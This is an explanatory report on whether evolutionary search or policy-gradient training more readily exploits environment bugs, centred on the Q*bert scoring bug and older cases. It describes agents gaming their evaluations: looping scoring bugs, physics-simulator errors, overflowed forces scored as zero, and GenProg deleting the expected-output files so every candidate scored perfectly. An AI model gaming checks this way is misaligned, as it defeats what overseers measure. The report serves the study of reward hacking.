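# Evolutionary search and policy-gradient training as finders of environment bugs

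## Environment bugs and the two ways of training an agent

Software agents that learn by trial and error sometimes earn reward by exploiting a programming error that nobody knew about. For example, a game might fail to move on to the next level and award points endlessly, or a physics simulator might give a badly placed limb a push that has no physical cause. Agents find such errors under both policy-gradient training and evolutionary search. Policy-gradient training gradually adjusts an agent toward the actions that went well. Evolutionary search makes many varied copies of an agent, scores them and builds the next round from the better ones. It is an open question whether the choice of method affects which errors agents find, and in particular whether evolutionary search finds them more readily.

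Much of the suspicion that evolutionary search finds more environment bugs than policy-gradient training comes from one result. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolutionary method from the 1970s, and one run in Q\*bert found a scoring bug worth close to a million points. Evolutionary computation also has an older stock of such stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 of them, chosen from 90 submissions. Reinforcement learning has its own stories too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning, many from agents trained with policy gradients or related methods. Both papers gathered surprising cases without counting the runs in which nothing odd happened, so they show that both kinds of training find bugs but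 provide very little evidence about which finds more.

### Policies, rewards, bugs and loopholes

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In most of the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, written θ. The Q\*bert network had about 1.7 million of them. An episode is one complete run, such as one game of Q\*bert. The environment is the game or simulator together with the code that keeps score. It gives the agent rewards during the episode, and their total is the episode's return. Researchers who work on evolutionary search call this total fitness.

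Suppose a cart in a game carries parcels to a depot and earns a point each time a parcel enters. One trained cart repeatedly carries the same parcel in and out. The builder wanted deliveries but rewarded entries, so the cart has found a reward loophole, a way to score highly against the designer's intent while the environment works as built. Another cart wedges a parcel against the door frame, where a fault in the collision code registers a new entry sixty times a second although the parcel never moves. These false entries are an environment bug, which is behaviour of a game, simulator or evaluation program that its builders did not intend. An exploit is a policy, program or plan that gains reward from either a reward loophole or an environment bug.

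The two anecdote collections make roughly the same distinction. Lehman and colleagues separate "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which evolution exposes an unknown fault in software or hardware. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed objectives from flawed environments, but one of their cases could have gone in either category. Agents training for small StarCraft II battles learned to run out of the zone in which the training code controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent computer player then took over the fighting. The designers repaired the boundary logic, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had instead penalized the agents for handing over control, Dharna and colleagues would have classified it as a flawed reward. A tally of bugs per algorithm therefore depends somewhat on who classified them and how the problems were fixed.

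### Policy-gradient training

The policy in this family does not name one action. It gives every available action a probability, and the agent draws from those probabilities at each step. Training then repeats a short cycle: play a batch of episodes, add up the reward in each, shift the weights so that the actions from well-paid episodes become more likely, and play again with the new weights. The direction of the shift comes from this formula:

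$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

On the left, J(θ) is the policy's average return, and its gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that average fastest. On the right, π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took in the situation it saw at step t. The gradient of the logarithm of that probability is the direction that makes the same action more likely next time. R, the return of the episode, determines how far the weights move. A large return moves them strongly toward everything the agent did in that episode, and a negative one moves them away. E is the average over episodes, in practice over those in the batch.

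The formula has no term for how the game works internally. R is only a number, so a point from a faulty collision check counts as much as a point from a delivery.

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from R, roughly the return they expect, so that only better-than-usual episodes make their actions more likely. They also weight each action only by the rewards that came after it. *Extra Material*, part of a set of OpenAI teaching notes, proves that the terms for earlier rewards average out to zero. A3C, TRPO and PPO, the policy-gradient algorithms most often compared with evolution, are more elaborate.

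Suppose the network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. When the agent takes an action that had probability p, the formula gives that action's score a push of R times (1 − p). For an action with probability one in a thousand, the push is 0.999 R, almost the largest possible. But the agent takes that action only once in a thousand chances on average, and in a batch where it never occurs, its reward adds nothing to the update.

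### Evolutionary search

The evolution strategy (ES) that revived interest in this family came from OpenAI. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, start from one weight vector θ and make n noisy copies of it. Each copy is θ + σε, where ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one for every weight, and σ sets how large the disturbance is. Every copy plays an episode and reports its return F. The update is

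$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \, \epsilon_i$$

with α a step size. In words: add up all the random disturbances, each in proportion to the score of the copy that carried it, and move the weights a little way along the sum. Disturbances that helped dominate the sum, and the rest largely cancel.

Salimans and colleagues test every disturbance together with its exact opposite, so each pair contributes only the difference between its two scores to the sum. They also replace raw scores with ranks, which removes the influence of outliers. A copy that comes first with a score of a million then counts for no more than one that comes first narrowly.

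Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an older, simpler version called canonical ES. It makes 798 noisy copies, keeps the best 50, and moves the network's weights by a weighted average of the noise added to those 50. Higher-ranked copies count more in the average, and under their formula the top copy supplies about 8 percent of the total.

A genetic algorithm (GA) omits the averaging. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a version on Atari in which a population of about a thousand networks each plays an episode, and the highest scorers become parents. To make a child, the algorithm picks a parent at random, copies it and adds bell-curve noise to its weights. It fills every place in the next generation this way except one, which goes to an unaltered copy of the best network so far, a practice called elitism. Because a mediocre network can score well in one episode by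 luck, the algorithm tests each of the top ten on another 30 episodes before choosing the best. The method never computes or estimates a gradient, yet it evolved networks with more than four million weights.

Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidates for many kinds of behaviour, rather than only the highest scorers overall. MAP-Elites, the standard example, divides possible behaviours into a grid and stores the best candidate found so far for each cell. Lehman and colleagues describe its use on a simulated six-legged robot, with a grid based on the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The algorithm looked for the fastest gait in every cell, including the one in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that this cell would stay empty, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Novelty search, a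 related method, ignores the score and favours behaviour unlike anything in its archive. In the version that Such and colleagues ran, a candidate's novelty is its average distance from the 25 most similar behaviours in the archive.

### Where the families overlap

These methods do not sort neatly into gradients on one side and evolution on the other. Salimans and colleagues set their own method beside the policy gradient and show that the two have the same form:

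$$\text{policy gradient: } \ \mathbb{E}\left[ R \, \nabla_\theta \log p(\text{actions} \mid \theta) \right]$$

$$\text{ES: } \ \mathbb{E}\left[ R \, \nabla_\theta \log p(\text{noisy weights} \mid \theta) \right]$$

For bell-curve noise, the gradient of the second logarithm is ε/σ. Substituting this and replacing the average with a sum over n copies gives the ES update above. OpenAI's ES is thus a REINFORCE-type estimate that randomly samples weights instead of actions.

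Policy gradients and ES differ in where they add randomness and how long it lasts. Policy gradients use action noise, which is redrawn at every step, so the cart may happen to turn left at one crossing and right at the next one like it. ES uses parameter noise, which is drawn once and held for the whole episode, so a copy whose altered weights favour left at such crossings keeps that bias until the episode ends.

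Researchers have drawn the boundary in different places as a result. Such and colleagues class OpenAI's ES with the gradient-based methods and present their GA as the truly gradient-free alternative. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also call OpenAI's ES equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm, and they distinguish it from their canonical ES. The difference between those two versions of ES looks smaller than their labels suggest, since canonical ES also moves one weight vector along a score-weighted average of disturbances. This report follows common usage and calls all three algorithms "evolutionary search". But if an ES finds a bug that PPO misses, the cause may be parameter noise or some detail of the scoring rather than anything especially evolutionary.

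### Edge instantiation and the dispute over trained agents

Exploits also interest people who don't work on simulators, because they bear on a general argument about goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, uses the title term for cases where the best way to meet a stated goal is a weird extreme that the goal's author did not intend. His example is a machine told to produce as many smiles as possible. It can produce the most by making each smile as small as possible, so the optimum is a universe full of molecular smiley faces rather than a happy population. Prohibiting one extreme tends to move the optimum to another. For example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the building, and if it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines that do the flooding.

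These examples are closer to reward loopholes than to environment bugs, since the world in them works properly and the flaw is in the goal. They resemble bugs in that the behaviour with the highest reward is one the designers did not foresee. In the parcel game, that behaviour is wedging a parcel in the door frame. Yudkowsky also holds that the problem is much less severe for agents that are not advanced, because they search a smaller space of solutions, so a cheating Atari agent is at most a weak instance of the problem he describes.

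Dharna and colleagues suggest, based on such cases, that designers can rely less on ordinary constraints as optimizers become more capable. Because different methods produce similar exploits, they also argue that the problem isn't specific to one algorithm. In one example, they pair the elbow-walking robot with a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet almost clear of the ground. This comparison is less clean than it looks because the humanoid's training method, PPGA, combines policy gradients with a quality-diversity search for varied gaits. The researchers had also switched off the rule that ends an episode when the body drops too low. Ordinary policy-gradient training might never have found this gait.

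The objection comes from Alex Turner (2022), who argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people wrongly picture trained agents as maximizers of reward. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will reach the highest-reward behaviour assume that it explores thoroughly enough to find that behaviour. Real learners don't explore that thoroughly, and Turner points out that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but it can't reinforce an action the agent has never taken. On this view, an environment can contain a huge reward indefinitely without a gradient-trained policy learning to pursue it.

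Turner asks whether agents come to care about reward itself, and he limits his essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, doubts that incomplete exploration would leave an agent caring about the task unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replies that the reward may match the task well enough early in training for the agent to settle on the task as its goal before it meets a case where the two differ.

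The objection is somewhat weaker when applied to environment bugs. Dying does a simulated agent no lasting harm, and it can play millions of episodes, so Turner's main reason for expecting narrow exploration is absent. He also considers an agent that presses its reward button by accident early in training, which would make a second press more likely. His remedy is to keep the button out of reach, but developers cannot do that with a bug they have not found.

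Evolutionary search has the same limit. A genetic algorithm can select only among the networks it has scored, and an ES can move only along perturbations it has tested. Neither evolutionary search nor policy-gradient training can learn an exploit until a random draw produces it, or produces behaviour close enough to earn part of the reward. Any advantage evolution has must therefore come from what its random draws produce or from how it uses a successful one.

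## The Q\*bert scoring bug found by an evolution strategy

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and changing every cube completes the level. The main enemy is a purple snake called Coily, which chases the player. The million-point bug that Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported is in the version for the Atari 2600 home console. Their experiment never trained a policy-gradient agent, and several of its settings made large exploits easier to find than in most Atari research of the time. The discovery is therefore weak evidence that evolution finds bugs reinforcement learning misses, though people often cite it as an example.

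### The training runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained OpenAI's evolution strategy (ES) and a plain ES from the 1970s on eight Atari games to see whether OpenAI's good results depended on the particular design of its ES. OpenAI had not released its Atari code, so the researchers wrote their own version with help from Tim Salimans.

The network follows the design of DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, with small changes. It takes the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and scores each joystick action. The agent always picks the highest-scoring action, never a random one, and holds it for four frames. Training episodes differ because noise is added to the network's 1.7 million weights and because each episode starts with a random number of idle steps, up to 30.

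Salimans and colleagues had found that in some games, networks with randomly changed weights tended to press the same button whatever was on the screen. To address this, they used virtual batch normalization, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept. It rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of reference screens, here 128 from random play, which makes an untrained network respond to small differences in the image.

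Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current network while the other 399 ran two noisy copies each, which gives the 798 copies per generation. Every copy played one episode, and only the top 50 counted toward the update. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried averaging the top 10, 20, 100, 200 and 400, and found that the best number varied by game. They reported "up to thousands" of updates per run, and one thousand updates would take about 800,000 episodes.

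They ran each algorithm three times per game on 400 processors for ten hours, and labelled the results "5 hours" because 800 processors would do the same work in five. They then tested each run's final network on 30 episodes, each of which again began with a random number of idle steps. The Atari emulator has no randomness, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, so without the idle steps a network that always takes its top-scoring action would play the same game 30 times.

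### Baiting Coily, and the blinking platforms

Canonical ES produced two odd ways of playing Q\*bert. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops working on the level. It waits until Coily is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid, and Coily jumps after it and dies. The agent loses a life, but killing Coily earns enough points for an extra life, so the agent can keep repeating the cycle. On this description, the behaviour is a reward loophole, because the rules for points and lives work as built.

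In the other, the agent completes the first level and then hops from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should then advance to the second level, but instead the platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million within the episode's time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the game failed to advance.

The press treated the bug as new. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have ever found it. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC, "This certainly doesn't look right," and said he didn't think the arcade version would behave the same way. He had not worked with the console port's code, so his remark supports calling the behavior a bug but does not explain it.

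Some players disagreed about whether the bug was new. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, a user called FujiSkunk recalled hitting it often enough to know it was a bug in the game, though he could never trigger it reliably and had not noticed the extra points. He associated it with moving the joystick while the game was still adding the end-of-level bonus, and he was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the board. Another user, R.Cade, tried to move after completing the level, could not, and wondered whether the researchers' emulator was at fault. A few weeks later, gsampson35 reported reproducing the bug on his own console and posted a video. His method was to follow the agent's route, pause for a split second when the level ended, and then move. If he is right, the bug is in the game rather than the researchers' software.

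FujiSkunk also knew a version of the baiting trick in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid just as Coily lands there. Coily follows, and the game doesn't count the player's death. That looks more like a bug than a loophole, so even this behaviour is hard to classify without reading the game's code.

The most detailed explanation of the blinking platforms came in July 2020, from a user called ChildOfCv in a thread that LS650 (2018) had opened. The timer that counts down the level bonus sits in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row where an object can be. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once, and ChildOfCv guessed that such a move, made as the level ends, puts Coily in a row below the bottom of the pyramid. The game would then keep writing Coily's horizontal position over the bonus timer, so the timer would never reach zero and the level would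 never end. ChildOfCv called this a theory and had not checked it against the console's memory. It fits FujiSkunk's recollection, and it would make the bug depend on exactly where Coily is at one moment.

### The six scores

These are the five-hour Q\*bert results of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, with the three runs of each algorithm ordered by mean. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over 30 test episodes.

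| Run | OpenAI's ES | Canonical ES |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 |
| Worst | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |

A deviation of zero means the network got the same score in all 30 episodes. The deviation of 433,050, which is larger than its mean, comes from the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that 22 of the 30 episodes gave a low score. In *meta_pop*, a public copy of the code, liorfuks writes that the bug appeared in 8 of the 30 episodes and advises anyone who wants to see it to rerun the network until it appears.

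The two figures in the table are enough to recover roughly what each kind of episode paid. Suppose that a fraction p = 8/30 of the episodes score H and the rest score L. Then

$$\text{mean} = pH + (1-p)L, \qquad \text{deviation} = (H-L)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The square root is about 0.442, so H − L is about 979,000, which puts H near 981,000 and L near 2,100. If the standard deviation is the sample version, which divides by 29 instead of 30, H is near 969,000 and L near 6,500. Both values of H fit the description "close to 1 million".

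The network that exploited the bug usually played badly. It scored a few thousand points in about three episodes out of four, so its median score would have hidden the bug. Those low scores were probably well below the 12,775 that the best OpenAI ES network scored every time.

### What the study compared

In their abstract, Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that ES has "very different performance characteristics than traditional RL algorithms", and that on some games it learns to exploit the environment. They base this on watching agents play. The only other algorithm they trained was OpenAI's ES. As the previous section explained, that algorithm is close to a policy gradient with the noise moved into the weights.

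Canonical ES found the bug in one of three runs and OpenAI's ES in none of three, which is too few runs to establish a difference even between the two versions of ES. If both were equally likely to find the bug and exactly one of the six runs did, there would be a one in two chance that it was a canonical ES run. And if OpenAI's ES found the bug in a third of its runs on average, all three runs would still miss it about 30 percent of the time.

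The comparison is also less even than the table suggests. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three runs at each of the six settings for the number of top copies, so canonical ES may have had as many as 18 attempts at Q\*bert, against three for the algorithm it was compared with.

The paper's significance tests cannot show whether an algorithm tends to produce better networks. For each pair of runs, they compare 30 episodes from one trained network with 30 from another, so they can establish only that one network plays better than the other. Canonical ES comes out ahead in 9 pairs, behind in 7 and level in 8. Judging the algorithms would require comparing results across training runs, and there were only three per game.

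Scores also varied widely between runs of the same algorithm. After the shorter "1 hour" of training, three runs of the re-implemented OpenAI ES scored 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250 on Q\*bert. OpenAI's published score was 147.5, slightly below the 164 that random play earns. Because scores varied so much between runs and between implementations, a single very high score is weak evidence about the optimizer that produced it.

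### Settings that can hide an exploit

Reinforcement learning researchers usually trained Atari agents under different conditions from those in this study. Some of these differences would have made one or both of the Q\*bert behaviours less rewarding with any optimizer.

Scores in Atari games vary widely in scale, so many agents since DQN have clipped rewards, replacing each one with its sign (1, 0 or −1). *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes how an agent trained this way in Bowling learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because the big reward for a series of strikes is clipped to 1. In Q\*bert, clipping makes the reward for killing Coily the same as for any other scoring event, such as changing the colour of a cube, so the baiting cycle has little advantage over ordinary play.

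The effect of reward clipping on the blinking-platforms bug is harder to predict because it depends on how the game awards the points. The bug gives about 980,000 points over at most 25,000 steps, an average of at least 39 points a step. If the game adds them in small, frequent amounts, an agent trained with clipped rewards would still collect a reward on a large share of its steps, far more than it could earn by colouring cubes. If the game adds them in a few large amounts, clipping would remove most of the incentive to exploit the bug.

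Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they saw the effect of this in other games. Their best Space Invaders network hit the valuable mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then stood where enemies enter the game, collecting points for killing them.

Both versions of ES discard the size of a score when they rank the copies. But they rank by each episode's true total, so an episode worth a million always comes out ahead of one worth 20,000. Clipping, by contrast, changes each reward before the rewards are added up, which can reverse the order of two episodes.

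DQN and many later agents treated each lost life as the end of a training episode, to teach the agent to stay alive. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for such agents, notes that an agent trained this way cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. In the baiting trick, the agent gives up a life and gets another in return, but under this rule the training episode ends before the agent can benefit from the exchange. Chrabaszcz and colleagues deliberately let episodes run across all the lives to allow strategies that span several of them.

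The rule might have hidden the scoring bug too. In LS650's thread, a forum user called Atariboy noticed that the agent in the researchers' video jumps off the bottom row three times in quick succession, then finishes the first level on its last life. An agent trained to treat every death as final would be unlikely to begin a game that way. It is unclear whether the early deaths help trigger the bug. One player wondered whether being on the last life mattered, but FujiSkunk doubted it.

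Reinforcement learning agents, like evolved ones, learn to sacrifice lives when their training lets them profit from it. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a known exploit in the game Road Runner, in which deep reinforcement learning agents die at a precise moment to repeat part of the first level, where scoring is easier than in the second. Something similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge with *Go-Explore*, an exploration method for games with rare rewards. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the version that trains a policy learned to give up lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It then often reached the treasure room with no lives left, where a separate bug in the emulated game blocked the way to the next level. The researchers solved this by ending each episode at the first death.

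Most Atari agents are scored on the plain total of their rewards but learn from a discounted total, in which a reward k steps in the future counts for only γ^k of its value. According to Machado and colleagues, agents generally do better when trained this way, though it discourages them from delaying points. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 percent of its value.

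Discounting also limits what an endless stream of points can be worth. A steady 39 points a step adds up to

$$39 \times (1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{39}{1 - 0.99} = 3{,}900$$

however long it continues. To an agent that learns from discounted rewards, the million-point bug is therefore worth about 3,900 points at the moment it begins. That may still be much better than ordinary play. If colouring cubes brought 25 points every ten steps, for instance, its discounted value would be about 250. Discounting shrinks the prize without necessarily hiding it, and it matters most for actions taken long before the payout.

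**Episode length.** Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a fixed limit of 25,000 steps per episode. If a step is one decision held for four frames, that is 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play. This was not unusual, since many reinforcement learning papers allowed 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Machado and colleagues allowed only five minutes. At 39 points a step, the bug would yield at most about 175,000 points in that time. OpenAI's original ES changed its limit during training, for example to twice the average episode length, which would cut short any exploit that needs a long episode to earn its points.

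Anyone could run an ES with clipped rewards or PPO without them, so these choices are in principle separate from the optimizer, but in practice they tend to go together. Salimans and colleagues explain why policy-gradient methods tend to use discounting. The noise in a policy-gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, because every random action adds to it, whereas an ES draws its noise once per episode. Policy-gradient researchers discount partly to reduce that noise, but this biases the estimate when actions have effects far in the future. An ES can do without discounting. If evolution has an advantage on exploits with a late payoff, some of it may come from not needing to discount later rewards.

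### Seaquest and Enduro

ES also got stuck in bad strategies, which suggests that better exploration alone does not explain the strange good ones it found. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs converged on diving to the sea floor and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. The agent never learned to surface for air. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent held the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever it hit a rival.

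Chrabaszcz and colleagues call both strategies local optima because they score far more than random play and any small change makes them worse. After the full training time, the three canonical runs scored 2,850, 1,203 and 947 in Seaquest and between 69 and 87 in Enduro. The training curves show both versions of ES stuck at one score for long periods in many games.

Policy-gradient agents struggled with the same two games. *IMPALA* (2018) introduced a large-scale policy-gradient agent from DeepMind in the same month as the Q\*bert study. The agent's deeper network scored 1,753 in Seaquest, less than the best canonical ES run, and zero in Enduro. ACKTR, an earlier policy-gradient algorithm, scored 1,776 and zero. ES's poor results in these games therefore give no reason to think that it explores worse than policy gradients, but they do count against the idea that it explores so widely that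 it could be expected to find the Q\*bert bug.

### Q\*bert scores of policy-gradient agents

IMPALA's deeper network also scored very high in Q\*bert, averaging 351,200 points over 200 test episodes, compared with 263,242 for the best canonical ES run. IMPALA trained on 200 million frames, while the ES study allowed up to a billion for its "1 hour" results alone.

The table below compares this score with others. The human and random scores are the reference values Atari researchers commonly use. The scores for IMPALA and ACKTR come from *IMPALA*, those for Rainbow and LASER from *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), and those for Ape-X, R2D2 and MuZero from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). A value-based agent learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

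| Agent | Type | Q\*bert score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, deep network | Policy gradient (actor-critic) | 351,200 |
| IMPALA, shallow network | Policy gradient (actor-critic) | 18,901 |
| IMPALA, one network for 57 games | Policy gradient (actor-critic) | 10,717 |
| ACKTR | Policy gradient (actor-critic) | 23,152 |
| LASER | Policy gradient (actor-critic) | 21,450 |
| Rainbow | Value-based | 33,818 |
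| Ape-X | Value-based | 302,391 |
| R2D2 | Value-based | 408,850 |
| MuZero | Planning with a learned model | 72,276 |
| Human reference | | 13,455 |
| Random play | | 164 |

The amount of training behind these numbers varies greatly, so the table should not be read as a ranking of methods. It does show that methods other than evolution reached scores of this size, contrary to one version of the usual story.

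Among the policy-gradient agents, IMPALA's deep network stands out because it scored more than eighteen times as high as the shallow one. This suggests that the deep agent was playing differently, but the score alone doesn't show how. An average of about 350,000 could come from an agent that triggered the blinking platforms in 36 percent of its episodes and scored little in the rest, if the platforms give about 980,000 points. It could also come from an agent that played level after level competently without triggering the bug, or from one that had learned to bait Coily. IMPALA's table gives only the mean, but a standard deviation as large as the one in the ES study would have strongly hinted at the bug.

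The high scores of Ape-X and R2D2 are just as ambiguous. Both agents played under a 30-minute limit, close to the limit in the ES study, and neither result comes with a description of how the agent earned its points.

More ordinary policy-gradient training produces much lower scores. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent tuned a PPO training program for Q\*bert and raised its score from 475 to 5,000, about where the weakest canonical ES run had finished. The largest single gain, from 1,325 to 3,875, came with a move to 32 parallel copies of the game. The agent warned in its notes that the same configuration can give very different scores. It is therefore risky to infer much from one PPO run that missed the bug, or from the one ES run that found it.

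No published work appears to show a policy-gradient agent using the blinking-platform bug, or to show that such agents fail to find it under the conditions of the ES study. Recordings of IMPALA's test games would probably settle whether a policy-gradient agent has used the bug, since the blinking is easy to see. Testing whether such agents fail to find it would take many training runs of each method, with unclipped rewards, episodes that span all the lives and the same amount of play.

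## Bugs that evolution exploited in simulators and circuits

The Q\*bert bug was in a commercial game, but most of the older stories about evolution come from simulators that researchers built or adapted for their experiments. In many of these cases the researchers traced the flaw, but nobody has fully traced the one behind Q\*bert's blinking platforms. Unless otherwise noted, the accounts below come from Lehman and colleagues, whose contributors mostly described their own experiments.

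### Free energy from physics errors

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that controlled their joints. He scored swimmers on their speed through simulated water.

The simulator advanced the creatures in short time steps. At first it used Euler's method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each step. The error is small for slow movements, but fast ones can gain energy from nowhere. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how quickly this gets worse. If the weight has angular frequency ω and each step lasts a time h, every Euler step multiplies its energy by

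$$1 + (\omega h)^2$$

when the correct factor is exactly 1. With ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent over 100 steps. With ωh = 0.3, it grows more than 5,000-fold. Water drains energy, so the numbers for a swimmer would differ, but fast movement would still gain the most. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

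The jumpers exploited a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature touched the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. Sims patched both bugs, and later creatures moved in physically legitimate ways. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also points to a reel of "bloopers" showing some of the unexpected methods of cheating.

His first walkers were scored on their average speed over the ground, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. The simulator handled the fall correctly, so this was a loophole in the reward, not a simulator bug.

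In 2013, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution controlled the number of cells, so it also affected the accuracy of the physics. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back out. Repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team raised the minimum body size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

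This exploit was possible only because evolution could change the robot's body. Policy-gradient training usually adjusts the actions of a fixed body, and in that setup it could not have shrunk the robot however well it explored. Evolution's reputation for finding bugs may therefore come partly from the kinds of problems researchers use it for.

### Forces and moves too large for the program

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to use genetic programming, which is evolutionary search over computer programs, to evolve software for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. In the system described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the evolved program set a brake pressure for every ten metres of cable, based on how much cable had run out and how fast the cable drums were turning. A simulator then calculated where the aircraft stopped and the forces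 on the cable, the aircraft's hook and the pilot. Programs received penalties for exceeding the limits, and a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. The programs were producing forces too large for the simulator to store, and it sometimes recorded them as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, so a program that would have torn the aircraft apart got a perfect score.

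A force slightly over the limit would have earned a heavy penalty, so a search that braked a little harder each time would probably have turned back before reaching the overflow. Genetic programming can skip the penalized forces in between. The programs in Feldt's published experiment could multiply any available quantities, and some could use exponentials, so one random change could make an output enormously larger. This way of writing controllers may explain the speed of the discovery as much as evolutionary selection does.

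The published results are much worse than those first near-perfect scores. In 80 runs, the best program failed 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst failed 3,609. These runs presumably came after the repair and suggest that the real problem was hard. Feldt also warned that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because every evolved program depends on it.

Feldt later saw evolution as a useful way to explore a problem before anyone writes the final software. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) reports that none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the limit on cable force, and suggests that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. This is reasonable if the simulator calculates forces correctly, but a force calculation had failed before.

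An evolved neural network also used very large numbers to win games of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, in a 1997 competition for an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. The board had no edges, and the network, a student's entry, had output units with an exponential response, which let it choose squares extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Evolution therefore favoured networks that made such a move immediately.

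### Walls, atoms and missing files

NERO is a video game in which players train simulated robots that evolve while the game runs. Players can put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up a vertical wall and over it. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls. Lehman and colleagues write that the robots evolved the wiggle "consistently", which suggests that this exploit appeared in more than one run.

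William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored each arrangement with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, but the model did not rule out two atoms occupying the same place. Evolution put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

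In one experiment, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, exposed a bug in the program that scored its candidate repairs. A candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring program gave full marks when the files were missing, so every candidate then got a perfect score.

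### The evolved radio

Experimenters can be wrong about what a test measures even on physical hardware, which has no integration errors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a 25 kHz signal from ten transistors and no capacitors. A genetic algorithm chose how to wire the transistors through a board of programmable switches, and a computer measured each real circuit's output for two milliseconds.

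Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded the strength of any output signal, even noise. The score was

$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just a otherwise. Here a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, and the fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so a perfectly steady signal gives 1. The final bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and k is a scaling constant. The 60 Hz threshold was there to keep out the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. Layzell had thus anticipated one outside signal, but the formula gave full credit to others.

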